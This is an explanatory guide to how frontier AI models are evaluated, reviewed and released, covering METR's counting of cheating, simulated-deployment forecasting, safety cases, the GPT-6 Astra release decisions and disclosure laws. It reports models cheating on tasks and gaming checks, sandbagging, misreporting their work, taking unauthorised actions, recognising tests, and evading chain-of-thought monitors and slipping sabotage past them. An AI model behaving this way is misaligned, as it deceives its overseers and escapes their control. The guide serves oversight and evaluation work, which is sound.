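The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and the same attempts, because the result depends on how cheating is counted. For example, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded.

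Reviewers want to know what a model can do without cheating, and none of these methods measures that. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the model look too weak. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes evidence. Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR, so little evidence remained, and the resulting range extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

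METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. Its earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a much more usable result of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol, METR relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

A developer that published only 11.3 hours would have followed METR's standard method and still misled its readers. The evaluation plan should specify in advance how graders will treat cheating, and the report should give the result under each reasonable way of treating it. If some of those results pass and others fail, the team needs to close the loopholes and run the test again. Cheating is also a finding itself, and it matters a lot for a model that will soon have access to customers' computers.

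### Models that recognise tests

METR also saw Sol reason about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test, and even a large number of trials would then give misleading results.

One way round this is to make the test out of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI has started to use before releases. It works in five steps:

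1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour and use its rate as a forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

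Williams and colleagues tried this on four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. To check whether the simulation looked like a test, they had GPT-5.2 produce responses in real use, in the simulation and in ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for mentions of being in a safety test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it.

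| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The ordinary tests were almost always recognisable, often by their format, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 had little more reason to suspect a test in the simulation than in real use. The SWE-Bench row shows the risk of relying on what a model writes in its reasoning. The model never mentioned a safety test there, although its copy could identify every transcript as a test.

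In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. The simulation's estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation by Williams and colleagues. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Reviewers most need to hear about the kinds whose rates changed substantially, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those 11.

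The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At a million responses a day, that would mean 352 cases instead of 17. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues blame the error mainly on differences between the simulation and the real system, and have since fixed what they think was the main one.

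The timing of the forecasts also matters, because a release decision can use only forecasts made before it. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real results. They therefore couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late for the release decision. The method's best catch, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was also retrospective. The method would have revealed it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then.

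Coding agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model can't safely repeat a user's commands on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to some services. They then used GPT-5.4 as a judge to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

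Outsiders can use the method without private data, though less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An institute or a nonprofit could therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts.

Simulation can't replace tests for rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet at a million conversations a day it would happen about once every ten days. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests. Reviewers should want simulations of ordinary conversations to estimate how often common problems occur, and hard tests to find out how bad rare ones can get.

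For tests that the model can recognise, the team can at least split the results by whether the model mentioned being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 14 of 1,000 runs, or 1.4%. If it mentioned a test in 300 runs and misbehaved in none of them, the rate in the other 700 is 2%. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a gap like this is a reason not to trust the 1.4% figure.

### The sign-off decision

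The reviewers have four options.

| Decision | What justifies it | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The report covers every planned test, and the results stay within the limits even after allowing for uncertainty | Takes this exact build to the release decision |
| Retest | The result depends on a faulty test, weak effort, a disputed grading rule or a model that recognised the test | Fixes the problem and updates the plan before running the test again |
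| Raise the tier | Sound tests put the model at a higher threshold, or can't rule it out | Applies the stricter controls at once and prepares the missing add-ons |
| Return to training | Sound tests show a fault in the model's behaviour that safeguards can't reliably contain | Finds the cause, retrains the model and tests it with new questions |

Retesting is the easiest option to abuse, because a team can always find something wrong with a test that its model failed. The reviewers should ask whether they would have ordered the retest if the same flaw had produced a good score. Both the original result and the retest result stay in the report.

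A model that is more capable than expected should move to a higher tier, since more training won't usually make it harmless. A model that cheats, deceives users or ignores limits should return to training, and the new version then needs close attention because the training may have taught it to hide the behaviour. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, in case that model had learned to avoid detection.

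The coding agent scores 58%, but the range of uncertainty crosses the 60% limit, so the safety panel asks the outside evaluators to retest it on 400 new tasks of the same kind. The panel fixes that number beforehand so that nobody can stop when the score looks good. The agent solves 214 of the new tasks. Together with the first 200 tasks, that makes 330 out of 600, or 55%, with a range of 51% to 59%. The panel signs because the whole range is now below the limit.

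## The release decision

By this gate, the reviewers have judged what the release candidate can do. Someone must now decide whether the company may release it, and must accept the remaining risk. For a system in the highest tier, that person relies mainly on the safeguards report and the safety case, then writes the outcome in the decision record.

### The safeguards report

A safeguards report matches each threat to a protection, then describes how testers attacked the protection and how often they got through. The team sets the limit for each result before the tests begin. For the coding agent in the earlier example, the main table might look like this:

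| Threat | Protection | How testers attacked it | What got through | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal asks for help with a break-in | The agent refuses | 1,000 disguised requests | 6% | 10% |
| The agent agrees to help the criminal | A classifier blocks the answer | 1,000 harmful answers from a version without refusals | 4% | 5% |
| A web page contains hidden instructions | A filter removes hidden text | Pages written to deceive the agent | 1% | 2% |
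| The agent goes beyond its task | Live monitoring stops it | 50 planted cases of misbehaviour | 2 cases | 5 cases |

The report should describe the attacks only in general terms, because anyone who got hold of a working method could use it. Testers can keep the details in a separate file for the few people who repair the protections.

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now considers flawed. Plainly worded test questions are a poor simulation of an attack, because an attacker will reword a request until the model helps. The company's 2025 framework suggests more direct measures. Testers can record how much effort each success takes, how fast staff fix a new jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals), and how many accounts they can open without being noticed. To check a monitor, they can train an agent to be as hostile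 as possible and count how often the monitor catches it.

Testing each protection separately can give a misleading estimate of how many requests get past all of them. In the table, 6% of disguised requests get past the refusals and 4% of harmful answers get past the classifier. If the two failed independently, only 0.24% of disguised requests would get past both. But a disguise that gets a request past the refusals may also help the answer get past the classifier. If the classifier misses 30% of the answers to such requests, 1.8% get past both, which is 7.5 times as many. The testers should therefore attack the whole system as well as its parts.

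### A safety case for the coding agent

Every protection can meet its limit even if the team set the wrong limits or overlooked a threat. The safety case must address both possibilities, because it is the full argument from the evidence to a conclusion about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the safety case from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole organisation. A safety case assesses one system, and developers can use it to explain how they applied the more subjective parts of their framework.

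The coding agent's team starts with the top claim:

*Build 212 of the agent, with its command line, web browser and protections, is acceptably safe for business customers to use for programming until 21 May.*

The claim names the system, the users, the use and an end date. The team also has to define "acceptably safe". It counts a death, or more than $100 million of damage from one incident, as severe harm. It considers the risk acceptable if at least two separate barriers block each known route to such harm and each barrier has met its limit. Reviewers can check this definition, though another company might choose a stricter one.

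Next, the team divides the top claim into sub-claims that must all be true. One way is to take each dangerous event in turn, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) does in a worked example about weapons capabilities and deceptive models. The hazard analysis for the coding agent lists four routes to severe harm: misuse by a criminal, hijacking through hidden instructions, misbehaviour by the agent itself, and theft of the weights. The team also needs a fifth sub-claim, that there is no other serious route, because otherwise the argument covers only the dangers the team thought of.

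For each sub-claim, the team then lists the supporting evidence and the strongest doubt. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal can't use the agent for a severe attack | It solves 55% of the hacking tasks, below the 60% limit, and the refusals and classifier met their limits | No test lasted more than an hour, and real attacks can take weeks | Limit sessions to one hour until longer tests are complete |
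| Hidden instructions can't cause severe harm | 1% of attacks succeed, and the agent can reach only one customer's code | Attackers will find new methods | Repeat the test every month |
| The agent won't cause severe harm by going beyond its task | Monitoring caught 48 of 50 planted cases, and staff can stop the agent in four minutes | The agent may have recognised the tests | Compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in internal use |
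| Nobody can steal the weights | Hired attackers failed to reach them in three weeks | An employee has better access than they had | Require two people to approve every copy |
| No other route leads to severe harm | An outside reviewer made a separate list and found no new route | Both lists may have the same blind spot | Accept the doubt as residual risk |

Finally, the team has to explain why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. The 55% score matters only if the tasks require the same skills as a severe attack.

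When the top claim requires every sub-claim to be true, reviewers should be less confident in it than in any single sub-claim. If they are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the sub-claims are independent, they should be only about 77% sure of the top claim (0.95⁵). Separate lines of support raise confidence because only one needs to hold. If there is an 80% chance that the agent lacks the skill for a severe attack, and an 80% chance that its protections would stop a criminal even if it had that skill, the chance that at least one holds is 96%.

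### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and would also need at least a basic understanding of its own circumstances, called situational awareness. They used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

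*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review carried out from outside the company. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic of every step, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for counter-examples, and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the safety case writers' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

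Barrett and colleagues called the tests "thoughtful" and praised Google DeepMind for publishing them. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't reliably as stealthy as top humans on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim the safety case depended on, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

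One reason is that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability during a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmless model would fail the stealth tests 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail them only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by 19. But if a stealthy model might hide its ability and fail 60% of the time, the same result multiplies those odds by only about 1.6.

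Most of the other gaps had nothing to do with the quality of the tests.

| Gap | Why it matters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the system | Tests of a model alone may not apply to one with tools and long-term memory | Describe the model together with its tools, memory and protections |
| No clear setting | "Internal deployment" could mean one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | State who will use the model, for what, and who will oversee it |
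| No definition of severe harm | Reviewers can't tell how strong the evidence has to be | Define the safety claim and justify it |
| No sign of when the case stops being valid | Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes are missing | Justify how long the case lasts and list the behaviour that would invalidate it |
| Unresolved doubts | Google DeepMind listed objections without estimating the risk they left | Assess each remaining risk and accept it openly |

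Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of a faulty software deployment. Both changes passed ordinary controls without anyone having to hide them. A model with the same access could perhaps do similar damage with one bad change.

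The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers defined severe harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Both events were accidents, so they show that a single change can cause enormous damage, but not how easily a model could get a deliberately harmful change past a reviewer.

The review has limits too. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They had little contact with the company and no access to its internal documents, so some of the missing material may exist. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to Google DeepMind.

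Their broader remedies include more realistic tests, more varied evidence, and checks on how the organisation works as well as on the model. If a developer has to keep evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They also advise reviewers to make their own list of risks before they read the developer's, so the developer's view doesn't influence them.

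One round of this review took about four person-months. No company will wait that long if the reviewers first see the safety case a week before launch. The coding agent's company could show outsiders the top claim and the system description when training starts, since neither depends on the final test results. Several gaps in Google DeepMind's case also didn't depend on test results, so the company could have closed them before running any tests.

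### Who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about release, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The group's chair makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI documents the group's decision and its reasons, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information. This is a modest check on leadership, because staff can find out when leaders have ignored the group's advice.

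OpenAI doesn't require its board to approve a release beforehand. The board can reverse a release afterwards, unless the model has open weights.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, objected that the structure treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike, and argued that every group in the process should have a veto. The objection still applies to releases under the 2025 version, because the chief executive can overrule a "no" as easily as a "yes". On paper, OpenAI's newer guidelines give individual senior leaders a veto over training runs, but not over the release of the finished model.

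Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council makes the release decision, according to the company's 2024 *Imagen 3* report. A group can be harder to pressure than one executive, but it may leave no member feeling personally responsible for the risk. A company with this arrangement should therefore also have one named person sign for the residual risk.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, would have sent high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have less reason than managers to worry about a missed launch date.

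### The decision record

A decision record lets someone who wasn't at the meeting find out what the company approved and why. The coding agent's record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Build 212, with the digest of each part |
| Decision | Release to 500 business customers |
| Conditions | One-hour sessions, identity checks, and monitoring that customers can't turn off |
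| Dissent | The evaluation lead wanted to wait for week-long tests. The executive replied that the session limit removes the need for now |
| Residual risk | About two successful hidden-instruction attacks a month, each limited to one customer's code |
| Exception | The team hasn't held a shutdown drill at night. It must do so within 14 days, and until then the agent runs only in office hours |
| Expiry | 21 May |
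| Signature | The executive's name and the date |

The conditions come from the doubts in the safety case. The team couldn't show that the agent was safe in long sessions, so the company doesn't allow them. A condition works best if software enforces it, because a rule that customers must stop after an hour would depend on thousands of people remembering it.

Residual risk should be described specifically enough for the executive to refuse it. "Some risk of prompt injection remains" is too vague because it could describe almost any agent. The estimate in the table assumes that 200 attacks a month reach the agent and 1% succeed, which is two successes a month. If the operations team counts ten in the first month, the company will know it has exceeded the risk it accepted.

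The record should include the dissenter's own words and the executive's reply. If the agent later does damage in long sessions, investigators can check whether someone predicted it and whether the company had removed the limit. A space for dissent on the form also makes dissenting a little easier, because a reviewer who says nothing has then chosen to leave it blank.

Approval shouldn't last longer than the evidence behind it. Part of the hacking result dates from 20 February and expires on 21 May, so the approval expires that day too, even though other results are newer.

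An exception lets a team go ahead before meeting every requirement. It needs a reason, an end date, a temporary protection and an approver other than the person who asked for it. If the team misses the date, the approval lapses. The safety lead should keep a list of all exceptions across the company to spot repeated ones. If six teams in a row have postponed the same drill, the company has in practice dropped the requirement without deciding to.

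### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with restrictions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming the model's Critical level. OpenAI identified two routes to severe harm, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, and concluded that its safeguards reduced both risks enough for release.

OpenAI combined refusals, classifiers and later detection of suspicious accounts to limit misuse. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still almost certainly get through at least once. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users the company considers a higher risk.

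To see whether Astra would act like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at these targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without the models' production safeguards.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports a less comforting result from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before its release in simulated cybersecurity exercises, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

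The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models faced different temptations. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. Astra may also have detected that the exercises were simulations. But a release panel would ask whether Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, and the two results support different answers. A decision record should include both results and explain which one the panel relied on.

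OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI noted that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Still, OpenAI was adding monitoring to every external use of Astra with tools, even though it reported that the model had become harder to monitor.

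OpenAI's main condition restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, the company trained it to work only on targets a researcher has permission to test. A conditional release can therefore be temporary, with the company serving most users while it works on a safer way to serve the rest.

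### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 as planned.

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was also more deceptive about which actions it had taken. It was more likely to continue without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work.

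Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and preventing laziness (giving up when a task gets hard). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Training that rewards persistence may also teach a model to ignore deliberate obstacles, such as permission requests. A team that measures only completed tasks would see the added persistence as an improvement and miss this risk.

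GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't the model that reached the live internet on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so the decision not to release it seems to have rested on its own test results. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would investigate the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and build later versions on the same base model. Refusing to release a model therefore doesn't have to waste all the work of training it.

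In September, OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest functions and released the rest. It didn't do so this time. Restricting access works when the danger lies in a particular ability that most customers don't need, but nearly every customer needs an agent that tells the truth about what it has done.

| Model | Decision in 2026 | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in September | Only selected users get the strongest cyber functions |
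| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back in September | Deception and unauthorised actions |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Released in October | Keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November | Has adjusted refusals after weaker results against jailbreaks |

GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, also reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework allows developers to reuse safeguards from an earlier release, which saves a lot of testing, but a model's price can change the result of that testing. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make up to ten times as many attempts. If a safeguards report gives an attacker's cost per success, the team has to recalculate it for the cheaper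 model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems similar to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a weaker result the second time. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published the pass mark and all three models' scores.

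### Whether a gate binds

A gate binds a company if it can force a decision that the company would rather not make. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's gate can do this, because the company gave up the launch of its best model just before a conference where it often announces new products. But its managers chose to stop, so the case doesn't show whether a written rule would have stopped them if they had wanted to continue.

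For models at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After the two-week pause in August, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place. Four days later, it confirmed Astra's level and described the safeguards.

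OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed the purpose of the rule. It is harder to judge whether it followed the wording, because the framework doesn't define a Critical standard in advance, and some work went on while the company was still deciding what to require. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version in late October.

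The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow OpenAI to release even a Critical model, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the competitor's release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

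The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the protections it requires depend on how careful that developer is. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no protections, the condition would allow OpenAI's protections to be only slightly better. Companies can also easily misjudge overall risk when they each assess it separately. If five models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, each company could call its own contribution small, but the combined chance would be about 5%.

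Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, used to contain a binding pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

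One argument for the change is that if one developer stops while others continue, dangerous models will still arrive, perhaps from companies with weaker safeguards, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over what happens next. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also gives outsiders false confidence.

The case against the new condition is that it will rarely apply, because only one company can have a significant lead at any time. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would, even though a close race is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would also have to judge its own lead with incomplete knowledge of models its competitors haven't released. A pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do is much easier for outsiders to check.

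Companies have still paused voluntarily since Transformer published *The end of voluntary pauses*, its article on the new policy. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next main training run. These decisions show that companies will sometimes stop without a pledge, but not that a company would stop when a competitor is about to overtake it, which is the situation the old pledge covered.

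Anthropic's chief executive now wants safety thresholds set in law. These would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so a company that paused to meet a threshold would no longer fall behind rivals that hadn't met it.

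## Reports to governments, auditors and the public

Legal thresholds can't bind a company unless someone outside it can find out what it did. Regulators and customers rarely see a developer's full artifact package, partly because some of it would help attackers, so the developer uses the same evidence to write several shorter documents, each for a different reader.

### Who receives what, and when

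A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each general-purpose model with systemic risk. In the United States, three states have passed laws that follow the same template. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

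| Document | Who receives it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | The EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
| California transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment |
| California internal-use summary | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
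| New York transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment |
| New York internal-use summary | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| New York disclosure statement | The same office | Before the developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, then every two years |
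| Illinois transparency report | The public | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois audit report | The public (a redacted version), the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| System card | The public | Usually at launch |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, gives the starting date for Illinois' transparency reports. Large developers in Illinois must also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper (2026).

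California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes training after the main run, so a developer near the 10^26 threshold needs to keep counting. For example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold if reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^25.

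The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but the report needs only seven basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. A small company could therefore release a very dangerous model in California without telling the public about the danger.

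California counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview for 20 business customers would probably count, so the developer should have the transparency report ready for the preview rather than the general launch.

None of these documents gives a regulator a say in whether a model is released. New York comes closest, because a large developer may not operate there without a current disclosure statement. But that statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains no information about the model's safety.

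### What goes into the EU Model Report

The Model Report is by far the most detailed of these documents. In it, the European Commission's code requires the company to explain why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins it used, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed with the model and whether outsiders influenced the decision. A developer with a good safety case and decision record will already have most of this information.

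The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks, with the method, the scoring and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. It compares the risk with and without protections. It also covers the system prompt, the topics the model should refuse, the security of the weights, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, the company should say so, because this could weaken monitoring.

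For each relevant evaluation, the company has to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This lets the AI Office look behind a score, but five samples often won't reveal much. If a model cheated in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. With 60 samples it would be about 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, and for evaluations that decide a model's tier it probably should.

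A company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risks. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish the new assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market. The code requires companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

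### One result in four documents

The company with the coding agent might have to produce all of these documents. The table shows how it might use the same internal evidence for three readers.

| Internal evidence | EU Model Report | California transparency report | California internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description | Design, training method, versions and system prompt | Uses, languages, kinds of output and restrictions | Which staff and systems use the agent |
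| Evaluation reports | All relevant results, with methods and samples | A summary of the results | Results that affect internal use |
| Safeguards report | Every protection and its limits | A summary of the steps taken | Protections in place inside the company |
| Outside evaluation report | The report itself, where confidentiality allows | How far outsiders were involved | Only findings about internal use |
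| Safety case and decision record | Why the risk is acceptable and how the company decided | A summary of the risk assessment | A summary of the risk from internal use |

The agent first solved 58% of its hacking tasks, and a larger retest brought the combined result to 55%. The Model Report should contain both figures, the reason for the retest and the test conditions. The transparency report could legally state only that the agent stayed below the company's limit for cyberattacks. A system card might give the 55% and leave out the first result.

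Each document could be accurate and still mislead when read alone. Copying also introduces errors. For example, someone who drafted the Model Report before the retest might leave the old figure in it. The evidence manifest can prevent this if every number in an outside document is labeled with the version of the internal report it came from. One person should compare all the outside documents before the company sends any of them out.

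Quarterly summaries can arrive too late. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and released the model on 3 September. A developer that filed summaries at the ends of June and September could do the same without telling the state until the model was public. It would be better to send an extra summary whenever a model may have reached a higher tier.

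### How OpenAI maps its documents to the law

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. When OpenAI makes a material change to the framework, it presents the change to the safety committee of its foundation's board and to the Irish company's board, then publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

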